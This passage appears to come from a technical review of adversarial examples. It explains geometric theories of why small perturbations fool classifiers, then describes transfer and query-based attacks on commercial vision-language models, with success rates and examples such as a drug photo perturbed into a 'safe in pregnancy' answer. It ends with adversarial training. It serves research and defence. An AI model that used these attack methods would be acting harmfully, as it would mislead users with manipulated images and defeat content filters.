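*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) tested what people can see in the perturbation alone. The researchers magnified 200 perturbations and asked people to identify the class of the photograph each one came from. People did significantly better than the 5% expected from guessing, and much better than a network given the same task. So some perturbations contain recognisable traces of the original object, perhaps because an attack can work by cancelling the evidence for the correct class. The relabelling experiments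 depend instead on perturbations that add evidence for the target class.

Small perturbations can affect people much more strongly when they are computed using networks trained to resist attacks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) asked people online to sort pictures altered this way into nine categories, and the changes strongly disrupted their answers. To fool a robust network, an attack has to alter features that survive small perturbations, and people seem to rely on more of those features ("Training on adversarial images").

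## Geometric explanations of why small perturbations work

The relabelling experiments suggest that many perturbations carry real information about a class, but they do not explain why such small changes have such large effects. Several geometric explanations treat each image as a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. A classifier divides this space into regions, one for each class. A small perturbation works when the region of a wrong class lies close to the image, and the explanations differ on why it is so close.

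### What linearity explains

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small perturbations work because networks are nearly linear, which lets many tiny changes to an image add up to a large change in the output. Designers choose nearly linear networks because they are easier to train. For example, a unit that replaces negative sums with zero is exactly linear wherever its sum is positive.

Adversarial images fill broad regions of the space of possible images. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit steadily in one direction, the logits changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range. The breadth of these regions helps explain why an image made for one network often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested instead that adversarial images lie in tiny, scattered pockets that random testing almost never finds.

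Linearity may also explain why different models make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple linear classifier on images that fooled a deep network. When the linear classifier was also wrong, it chose the same class as the deep network 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, whose units respond only to images near a particular point, the figure was 54.3%.

But Salvatore and colleagues point out that linearity alone does not easily explain why PGD works better than FGSM, which suggests that the network's nonlinearity also matters.

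Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, raise the more basic objection that extra pixels increase the effect of a perturbation but can also increase the score it has to overcome. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, first on images of 28 by 28 pixels and then on the same images enlarged to 200 by 200. The L2 size of the perturbation needed to fool the classifier on 99% of the digits grew from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to image width, so the typical change per pixel stayed at about 0.16.

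Enlarging a picture is a favourable case for their argument, because each new pixel carries much the same evidence as its neighbours. If the extra pixels carried little evidence but still had sizeable weights, the perturbation's effect would grow faster than the score.

Tanay and Griffin also showed that a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs can be robust, by building a linear problem with no adversarial images. Each picture has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gives pixels in the left half weights near zero and pixels in the right half equal weights. To change its answer for a picture whose right half is black, an attacker has to lighten that half to at least middle grey, which anyone would notice.

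### A boundary that tilts towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that natural images vary a lot in some directions of image space and hardly at all in others. Training penalises a boundary for misclassifying images, but tilting it towards a direction in which the images barely vary misclassifies very few of them, so the boundary can end up running close alongside the data.

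Suppose that images have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another. A classifier's weights form an arrow at right angles to its boundary. Tanay and Griffin calculate that turning this arrow towards the second direction, from 9 to 81 degrees away from the first, changes the answer for only 0.2% of images. But an image one unit from the centre in the first direction is then 0.16 from the boundary instead of 0.99, so a perturbation about a sixth as large is enough to change its classification.

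The tilt is the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes. On the 3s and 7s, it depended on the amount of regularisation, a penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting its training data too closely. The angle was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and 83 degrees with the weakest. With strong regularisation, the perturbations were visible and looked like a blurred 3 minus a blurred 7. With weak regularisation, they were fainter and looked like noise, much like those that fool deep networks.

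Tanay and Griffin therefore suspected that overfitting causes adversarial images in deep networks too. They were arguing by analogy, and they knew of no effective way to regularise a deep network to test the idea. Even for linear classifiers, regularisation stopped preventing the tilt after they rescaled the inputs.

Tilting a boundary can also improve accuracy. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, the faint texture varied little within each class but predicted the class very well, so relying on it made the classifier more accurate but also more fragile. Tanay and Griffin distinguish this kind of tilt from overfitting, which doesn't improve accuracy. The relabelling experiments suggest tilt that improves accuracy is common in deep networks.

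*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training against attacks removes the tilt. This would explain its observation that adversarial images lie closer to the range of natural images when the network was trained against stronger attacks.

### Features that share dimensions

Superposition is an explanation based on how a network stores features. A layer with 512 units can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. If each feature had one of these directions to itself, activating one feature would not affect the others. Networks appear to store many more features than this, so some directions must overlap. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, for example, has to compute 1,000 class scores from 512 activations.

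Write vᵢ for the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, and aᵢ for how strongly the feature is present. The layer's activation vector h is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. The network reads feature j by taking a dot product:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i other than j

The first term is the correct value and the sum is interference. Most features are absent from an ordinary image, so most terms in the sum are zero, and the network can learn to ignore small readings. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing those whose interference pushes the reading in the same direction. If feature j has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 others, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading for feature j.

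In a small invented example with three classes in two dimensions, the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The directions are (1, 0) for class 1, (0, 1) for class 2 and (−0.71, 0.71) for class 3.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the attack | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Network's scores | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.07 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Network's scores | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

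The attacker adds a little evidence for class 3, and the network's answer changes from class 1 to class 2. Class 1 still has the most evidence, so the new answer is wrong. If the network had three dimensions and used directions at right angles, the same change would affect only the score for class 3.

### Controlling superposition in small networks

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used toy networks, adapted from work by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. Each network compresses 100 input features into 20 numbers, then tries to reconstruct all 100. The sum of the squared compression weights is roughly the number of features the network stores, and dividing it by 20 gives the number per dimension.

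Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was present. Rare features seldom appear together, so the network can store more of them without much interference. They trained 30 networks, with each feature present in anywhere from 10% to 100% of the inputs. They attacked each network with perturbations one-tenth the size of a typical input and measured the reconstruction error.

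The networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Activating one feature in such a pair pushes the reading for the other below zero. The network's last step replaces negative values with zero, so this interference does little harm.

Changing the features' rarity also changes the test inputs, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, hide the effect. They also intervened in the other direction, training networks on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs, which reduced both vulnerability and superposition.

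Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of network to find out which features disappear. Of the 100 features, 70 were weak and 30 were strong, with values 30 times as large. Networks trained against attacks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested, while normally trained networks kept all 100 at two of those levels. This suggests a link with non-robust features, because a network under attack gains little from storing something an attacker can easily reverse. But the experiment treats weak features as the non-robust ones, and a perturbation of a given size naturally drowns out weak features first.

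### Indirect evidence from ResNet-18

For real networks, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a few features. An autoencoder limited to a fixed number of features at a time should reconstruct a layer's activations less accurately if the layer has more features in superposition.

Gorton and Lewis compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with three that other researchers had trained against increasingly large L2 perturbations. With autoencoders that could use 8, 16 or 32 features at a time, the more robust networks' activations were easier to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis could think of no cause except reduced superposition. But a robust network might have simpler activations for another reason, such as discarding fine detail.

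They also counted how many features were active in the last group of layers. The average was 126 for ordinary images, 128 after FGSM and 351 after PGD. This fits the idea that strong attacks activate many interfering features. Another possible explanation is that an autoencoder uses more features on any activations unlike its training data, although the small effect of FGSM shows that not every perturbation does this.

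Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, report results that conflict with the simple version of the explanation. They use a sparse autoencoder to calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation, then convert the shares into an effective number of features:

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F is 4 when four features have equal shares, and about 2.6 when their shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The amount of superposition is F divided by the number of units in the layer.

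Training against attacks reduced this measure when the task was hard or the network was small. On easy tasks, when the network had spare capacity, it could increase the measure and still make the network more robust. The total amount of superposition therefore cannot determine robustness by itself. The arrangement of the features may matter more. Gorton and Lewis had already suggested this after finding that some of their robust toy networks were less vulnerable than their superposition would predict.

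### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026, first published October 2025) directly test how the arrangement of features affects vulnerability in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their toy network receives evidence for k classes and must output the class with the largest total. All the information passes through a layer of m numbers, so the class directions must overlap when m is smaller than k.

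If W is the matrix that compresses the input and w_c is the direction from which the network reads class c, the best L2 perturbation for raising class t above class s is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

This formula also determines how much the attack changes the evidence for every other class. PGD found perturbations close to the predicted ones, with average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. Since the network is linear, the gradient must point roughly in the predicted direction, so the match mainly confirms the calculation.

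The stronger evidence comes from changing the overlap. With m equal to k, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial images. An attack counted as successful only if the class with the most evidence stayed the same. With m fixed at 2, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. Because these networks are all linear, the results also support Tanay and Griffin's claim that linearity alone doesn't cause adversarial images.

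If superposition explains these attacks, two networks with the same arrangement of directions should also have the same weaknesses, even if one arrangement is rotated, because rotating all the directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged. Stevinson and colleagues controlled how similar the arrangements were by changing which inputs tended to occur together. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights learned different arrangements, and 5% of attacks transferred. Pairing the inputs raised this to 33%. When a pattern linked all the classes, the arrangements were almost identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

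They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and other datasets, with a narrow layer before the class scores. In one example, an attack that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. The correlation between predicted and actual effects on classes other than the source and target was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two numbers and 0.16 when it had ten.

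These correlations show that overlaps affect the side effects of an attack, but the results give less support to the idea that overlaps make the network vulnerable. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies. The attacks had an L-infinity budget of 2/255, and the corrupted images had ordinary damage such as blur and noise.

| Numbers in the narrow layer | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Under attack |
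|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also notes that accuracy under attack stays low and roughly flat. Stevinson and colleagues take this as a sign that vulnerability does not result only from reduced capacity, since otherwise it would follow the other two columns. But in the same figures, removing most of the overlap between the class directions hardly helped. Of the images it normally gets right, the network still classified about 20% correctly under attack with the narrowest layer and only 15% with the widest. The experiment did not control features in earlier layers, which may still have overlapped.

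Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, but say they have not shown that it is necessary. They suggest that it may be the main cause in networks short of capacity and a minor one in others.

### How much of image space a class occupies

Salvatore and colleagues ask how much of image space a network confidently assigns to each class. They define the "perceptual manifold" of a class c as the set of all images x for which

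p(c | x) > 0.9

To sample this set, a program starts from random noise and follows the gradient to raise the probability of class c, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. It stops when the probability passes 0.9. The researchers collected up to a million images this way.

Strictly speaking, the set has as many dimensions as image space, because a small enough change in any direction leaves the probability above 0.9. The researchers instead estimate how many directions it extends in to a significant degree. One measure is the participation ratio:

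(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

Each λⱼ is the variance of the samples along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Variances of 1, 1, 1 and 0 give a ratio of 3, while 100, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.06. A second measure compares the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. This measure gives only a lower bound for very high-dimensional sets.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, and the second measure was at least 500. For real photographs of a single class, the two measures were about 10 and 20. An ImageNet network's set had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP gave a similar result, even for a caption of meaningless letters. Samples from all the networks' sets looked like noise.

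Goodfellow and colleagues had seen something similar in 2014. They gave a CIFAR-10 network images of random noise, and for 93.4% of them it assigned some class a probability above 50%.

To show why dimension might matter, Salvatore and colleagues model the set as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

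(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is a typical radius. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. In the d directions that the ellipsoid fills, a nearby point can match the image's position up to the limit set by R, so the first term counts only the other D − d directions. With D at 3,072, the first term is about 509 when d is 20 and only 2 when d is 3,060. In simulations, the total fell from about 500 to about 50.

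A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, still roughly four times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows. The toy model shows how raising the dimension brings the set closer, but it doesn't explain why real adversarial images are so close.

### The comparison of 18 networks

If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets that lie further from a typical image. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. But even the most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, far above the 10 for photographs. Their lowest-dimensional classes produced a few samples that people could recognise, including horses, dogs and deer.

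Part of this pattern may come from the method. The search starts from noise and stops after a small change if the network is easy to fool, so the samples still look like noise, which has a very high dimension. The dimension and the distance come from the same search, so they are not independent measurements. The 0.9 threshold is also stricter for robust networks, whose average confidence on correctly classified photographs is only 60% to 70%, and this alone could make their sets smaller.

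High dimension does not always make a classifier vulnerable. In Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white problem, random noise is almost exactly on the boundary because its right half averages middle grey. Brightening it slightly would put it in the "white" class, so samples found this way would vary in nearly all 10,000 dimensions. Yet the classifier is robust, because real black pictures are far from the boundary. For trained networks, however, Salvatore and colleagues checked that distances from photographs and from noise were strongly correlated.

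### How the explanations fit together

The explanations make some different predictions:

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | One gradient step should work about as well as many | PGD works better than FGSM, and some linear classifiers are robust |
| Boundary tilting | Perturbations should follow directions in which natural images hardly vary | The direct tests used linear classifiers |
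| Superposition | Overlaps should determine which perturbations work and where they transfer | Reducing overlap in a transformer's last layer hardly helped |
| Large confident regions | Robust networks should have lower-dimensional regions | The evidence compares existing networks and may partly reflect the sampling method |

These explanations are also largely compatible. Stevinson and colleagues see superposition as refining the linear explanation. In their view, linearity makes gradient attacks work, and the overlaps between features determine which directions are sensitive. They also expect attacks on overlapping features to push images outside the natural range, since natural images don't activate those combinations of features. The same prediction follows from boundary tilting.

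Salvatore and colleagues found that the confident regions of robust networks had far fewer dimensions overall than those of non-robust networks, and they argue that non-robust features alone can't explain this. If a network became robust only by ignoring certain faint patterns, those patterns could vary freely without changing its answer, so its confident region should not shrink in those directions.

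The best causal evidence comes from simple models, where researchers changed the overlap between features or the regularisation and saw vulnerability change. In ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis compared networks that had received different amounts of adversarial training. This can show that adversarial training affects the activations, but not that superposition caused the vulnerability. The comparison of 18 networks is correlational. A stronger test would be to reduce superposition, or the size of the confident regions, throughout a full-sized network without training it on adversarial images, and measure its robust accuracy.

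## Fooling models whose weights are hidden

Projected gradient descent needs the model's weights, which the companies behind the best-known vision-language models keep secret. An attacker can only send these models an image and a question, and read the reply. The attacker can either query the hidden model many times and use its answers to guide changes to the image, or compute the image on open surrogate models and rely on the attack transferring to the hidden model.

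### Learning from the hidden model's answers

If the model returns a score for each class, an attacker can estimate the gradient without seeing the weights. For a small step h in a direction u, the loss changes at a rate of about

[L(x + hu, y) − L(x − hu, y)] / 2h

Each estimate takes two queries, so measuring the rate separately for all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture would take 301,056 queries for a single gradient. Attackers therefore measure the rate along a few random directions at a time or, as in Square Attack, try random changes and keep those that help.

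If the model returns only the winning label, most small changes to a photograph don't change the output. The attacker can instead start from a picture that already gets the wanted label and move it in small steps towards the original photograph, undoing any step that loses the label. With enough queries, the picture may end up looking like the original while keeping the wrong label.

A vision-language model replies in text, which an attacker can turn into a score by measuring how closely it matches a description of the target. The score is a rough guide, partly because the model may word its answer differently each time. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested an earlier attack that uses the hidden model's replies to refine the image. It succeeded on 3 of 100 images against GPT-5, 2 against Gemini 3.5 Flash and none against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

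VISTA uses queries to the hidden model only to decide which parts of the image to change most. It computes the pixel values of the perturbation on open encoders. To choose the regions, it covers 40 of them in turn with a grey square and asks three questions about each version. One asks for a neutral description, one asks whether the target is present, and one suggests that it is. One more query about the uncovered image brings the total to 121. VISTA then concentrates the perturbation on the regions that, when covered, changed the replies most or made the model more likely to report the target.

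Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also ran a version that sends the questions to an open model, Qwen3-VL, and never queries the hidden one. It succeeded on 93%, 81% and 64% of images with the same three commercial models, compared with 97%, 85% and 70% for the version that queried them. With 100 images per model, differences of 4 to 6 points could easily be due to chance. Most of the success in both versions seems to come from transfer.

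### Matching a target image on open encoders

Vision-language models have no fixed set of classes to aim at, so current transfer attacks aim at a whole target image. They bring an encoder's embedding of the altered image close to its embedding of the target. In general form, they maximise

E[ Σₘ cos( fₘ(T(x + δ)), fₘ(x_target) ) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here fₘ is one of several open encoders, "cos" is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, T is a random crop or other transformation, and E is the average over these transformations. Since CLIP gives captions and images comparable embeddings, the target can also be text.

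Using several encoders favours changes that raise the similarity on all of them. Suppose change A raises the similarity by 0.30 on one encoder and lowers it by 0.05 on another, while change B raises it by 0.15 on both. Change B has the higher total and also seems more likely to work on an encoder the attacker has never seen. Averaging over transformations similarly discourages patterns that depend on exact pixel alignment or brightness, as it did for printed patches.

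Both measures make a large difference. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) computed their images on three CLIP encoders. The attacks succeeded on 44.5% of images with GPT-5.4, 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. With only one of the encoders, the rates fell to 6%, 23% and 14%.

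Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested the effect of changing the image's brightness and colour balance during the search. At each step, they made copies of the image at a quarter, half, one, two and four times its brightness, rescaled the three colours at random, and averaged the gradients. Without these changes, the average success rate on six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 67.5%.

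Their attack also compares parts of the two images. A single embedding can miss detail, so they sort each image's tiles into ten groups by how similar their representations are. An algorithm then matches the groups in one image with similar groups in the other, and the attack makes the matched groups more similar. Without this step, the success rate fell to 69.2%.

These comparisons used 100 pairs of source and target images per model. On 1,000 pairs, the full attack averaged 75.0% on the same six models, about ten points lower than on 100. Results from 100 pairs may therefore be quite inaccurate, even when they seem consistent across several models.

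### What plain gradient descent can do

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need these refinements. They ran ordinary projected gradient descent for 15,000 steps on a set of open CLIP models, with random transformations of the image. Their usual budget was 8/255.

In one test, the researchers took eight photographs of well-documented historical events, such as the first moon landing, and altered them to move their embeddings towards that of the text "fake news". They then asked six commercial and open models five times whether each event was real. In another test, they took photographs of ten public figures and perturbed each towards each of the other nine, making 90 images. The table gives the percentage of answers or images on which the attack succeeded. In the last column, an attack counts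 as successful whenever the model failed to name the person actually shown.

| Model | Event called fake | Chosen person named | Real person not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 22.2 | 84.4 |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5 | 54.4 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | declines to identify people | declines to identify people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5 | 35.6 | 95.6 |
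| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5 | 48.9 | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5 | declines to identify people | declines to identify people |

The figures for historical events are hard to interpret because the attack had in fact altered the photographs. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT an AI-generated portrait beside its altered version. All three identified the portraits as different people, but when asked which image was manipulated, they picked the right one and mentioned visible noise. Some of the "fake" verdicts may therefore be a response to the noise rather than to the intended meaning. Perturbing the photographs towards an unrelated text would help separate these causes.

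The identity results are clearer, because noise alone would be very unlikely to make a model name one particular person out of nine. Success also depended strongly on the budget. The models almost never named the chosen person at 4/255, and they did so much more often at 16/255 than at 8/255.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether perturbed images could change the advice models give. They perturbed a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, towards a supplement for pregnant women. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, called it safe during pregnancy every time they were asked. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning. In a shopping test, all the models preferred a $440 watch to a $50 one until the researchers perturbed the cheaper watch's picture towards a Rolex. Most models stopped recommending an Apple Watch when the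 researchers perturbed its picture towards a toy watch made of sweets, with a budget of only 4/255.

The researchers picked the images and targets in the advice and shopping examples by hand, so the examples show what can happen rather than how often. But a real attacker can also be selective, and can try several versions on the model in private before publishing one. If each version independently had a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one of five would work is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%. In practice, some photographs are probably harder to attack than others, which would make the gain smaller.

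### Misperception and disobedience

Zhang and colleagues distinguish their attack from jailbreaks, which get a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, which get it to follow an attacker's instructions. Under their attack, the model follows its rules and answers the user's question, but it misidentifies the image. A model that mistakes an acne drug for a pregnancy supplement has no reason to refuse the question or add a warning, so training it to refuse harmful requests does not help. Such errors can also let prohibited images through content filters.

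The distinction may also explain why some images transfer between models more reliably than others. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which images designed to cause misrecognition transferred consistently, but those designed to cause disobedience did not. They suggest that different encoders share the representations needed to recognise objects. When they started from random pixels and optimised towards the text "Elon Musk is smoking", the resulting image contained a recognisable figure with a cigarette and fragments of the words. So at least some of these perturbations seem to contain visible signs of the target.

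They imagine an attacker who can show the model any picture while the user sees another, to work out what misperception alone can achieve. Even this attacker can't make a model with access to the news announce that a living celebrity has died, since no picture makes that an honest answer. But suppose the user sees a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, the model sees a portrait of a specific one, and the user asks "who is it?" The model honestly names the person in the portrait, and the user concludes that this person has died.

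Written words in an image make the attack harder because many vision-language models read well, though the same ability makes them vulnerable to misleading text. A perturbed drug package still shows the drug's name, and the researchers had to raise the budget for packages to 32/255, which lets each colour value change by up to an eighth of its range. When they perturbed only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. It worked when they perturbed the whole screenshot, but failed again if the question asked what the article said.

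Long answers can also reveal the attack. When shown a perturbed picture of a box of the painkiller Tylenol, Grok warned against taking it during pregnancy and then mentioned Roaccutane, which the user could see was the wrong drug. Asking for a one-sentence answer removed the mention of Roaccutane. The perturbations are also sometimes visible, even at 4/255 or 8/255, especially in high-resolution pictures.

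### Results on models from the summer of 2026

In October 2026, Jia and colleagues reported tests they had run in August on five newer commercial models. They paired each of 1,000 source photographs with a randomly chosen target photograph and used a perturbation budget of 16/255. They computed the perturbations on three CLIP encoders and two other open models. For each tested model, the table compares their attack with the better of two earlier ones.

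| Model | Better earlier attack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Their average was 66.7%. The large gains on GPT-5.6 show that a low success rate may reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model.

Newer models were not consistently harder to fool. The same attack succeeded on 69.6% of images with GPT-5.5 and 82.2% with Claude Opus 4.8, and on somewhat fewer with their successors. But it succeeded on 77.6% of images with Gemini 3.5 Flash and slightly more with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash. Models released after August 2026 could be easier or harder to fool.

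The budget is also twice the one Zhang and colleagues usually used. When Yuan and colleagues varied the budget of their own attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the average success rate was 4.0% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. Attacks that have to stay very faint are thus still much less reliable than those behind the headline figures. The source and target don't need to look alike, however. In Jia and colleagues' tests, the average CLIP similarity between the original photographs was about 0.475 for successful attacks and 0.466 for failures.

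### How the scoring changes the result

Unlike a classifier's label, a description can partly match its target. In most of this research, the model under attack describes both the altered image and the target image, and GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack counts as successful if the rating reaches a threshold.

Jia and colleagues use a success threshold of 0.5. They instruct GPT-4o to rate two descriptions from 0.5 to 0.7 for "Same subject but different perspectives or missing details", and from 0.3 to 0.5 if they are related but not highly similar. They also tell it not to lower the rating much for extra information that doesn't contradict the other description. An answer that mentions both the original object and the target could therefore count as a success.

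Yuan and colleagues scored the same attack, called FRA-Attack, at four thresholds. The table gives success rates at a budget of 16/255.

| Similarity required | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| 0.7 | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

At a similarity threshold of 0.9, attack success rates ranged from 3.3% to 15.0% across the commercial models tested. This threshold is probably too strict for most purposes, since two accurate descriptions of the same photograph might not reach it. Comparing two descriptions of the target image from the same model would show how high a perfect attack could score.

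A low threshold, by contrast, can count failed attacks as successes. On the open model Gemma 3 27B, four weak attacks that almost always failed on other models were counted as successful on 54% to 68% of images at a threshold of 0.3. The model's descriptions may be vague enough to resemble many targets. Scoring unaltered photographs in the same way would show how often an image counts as a success without any perturbation.

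Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy use 0.3 as their standard threshold. Raising it to 0.5 lowers VISTA's success rate from 97% to 69% with GPT-5, from 85% to 59% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 70% to 31% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. To defend the lower threshold, they had three people judge whether each of 300 replies matched the target. The majority agreed with the automatic result in 93.7% of cases. This suggests that people accept fairly loose matches, though their answers may depend on how the researchers worded the question.

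The same results can also be scored by counting keywords. With FRA-Attack, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned at least one of the target's main objects for 92% of images but all of the main objects for only 28%, so the attack often conveys only part of the target scene.

Scoring doesn't explain every disagreement. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that M-Attack, a transfer attack from 2025, succeeded on 9% of images with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a threshold of 0.3. Yuan and colleagues report 77.0% for the same attack, model, threshold and budget. At 0.5, they report 42.1%, close to the 42.5% that Jia and colleagues found. The 9% looks like the outlier, perhaps because of different surrogate encoders or settings. This discrepancy matters because Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's largest claimed improvement over earlier attacks is on this model.

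### Whether reasoning first helps

Letting a model reason before answering made little difference to how often attacks succeeded. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, at a threshold of 0.5, the success rate went from 44.5% to 46.1% with GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% with Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 51.0% with Gemini 3 Flash. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found a small drop with Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 64% to 60%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the perturbation corrupts the visual information before reasoning starts, so the model has nothing correct to reason from.

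That may be only part of the explanation, because these models just had to describe a picture, which gave them little to reason about. Reasoning might help more when a question includes facts that conflict with what the model sees, or when the model can crop and enlarge the image to examine it again.

Searching the web isn't a reliable remedy either. Zhang and colleagues gave Google's reverse image search a photograph of Donald Trump perturbed so that models would see Elon Musk, and it returned results about Musk. A text search worked better. When they asked a model what the perturbed news article said about the person, it read the headline, found the full article online and gave the right name.

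## Training on adversarial images

Reasoning gives a model little protection against perturbed pictures. A more direct remedy is adversarial training, which makes the network itself harder to fool by attacking it throughout training and teaching it the correct answers for the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with FGSM in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues got much better results with PGD in 2017. The leading networks on the public leaderboard RobustBench all still use adversarial training.

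### One training step and its cost

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, and E is the average over images x and their labels y. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it with a short attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a typical set-up for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. Each training step goes as follows:

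1. Take a batch of one or two thousand images.
2. Give each image a random perturbation within the budget, then improve it with ten PGD steps of 2/255 while the weights stay fixed.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using their original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.

The program has to compute new perturbations for every batch, because those that fooled the network earlier in training may no longer work, while others now do.

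Most of the computation goes into the attack. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes (runs of the network on the batch), one for the forward pass itself and about two for backpropagation. An attack step takes the equivalent of about two forward passes, because it needs gradients only for the image, not the weights. Ten attack steps therefore take 20, and the weight update brings the total to 23, nearly eight times as much as ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues use a loss that also requires the network's output on the unaltered images, which raises the total to 27, or nine times as much.

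### Weighing accuracy against stability

That loss is called TRADES, and Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2019. It separates two goals, classifying the original image correctly and giving the same answer after a perturbation:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q. It is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over the classes, and it is zero when the two sets are the same. Suppose a network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9, and the worst perturbation lowers this to 0.6. The first term is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, and the divergence is 0.23. With β at 5, the second term is 1.13, so training mainly pushes the network to keep its predictions stable. If the probability fell only to 0.8, the second term would be 0.18.

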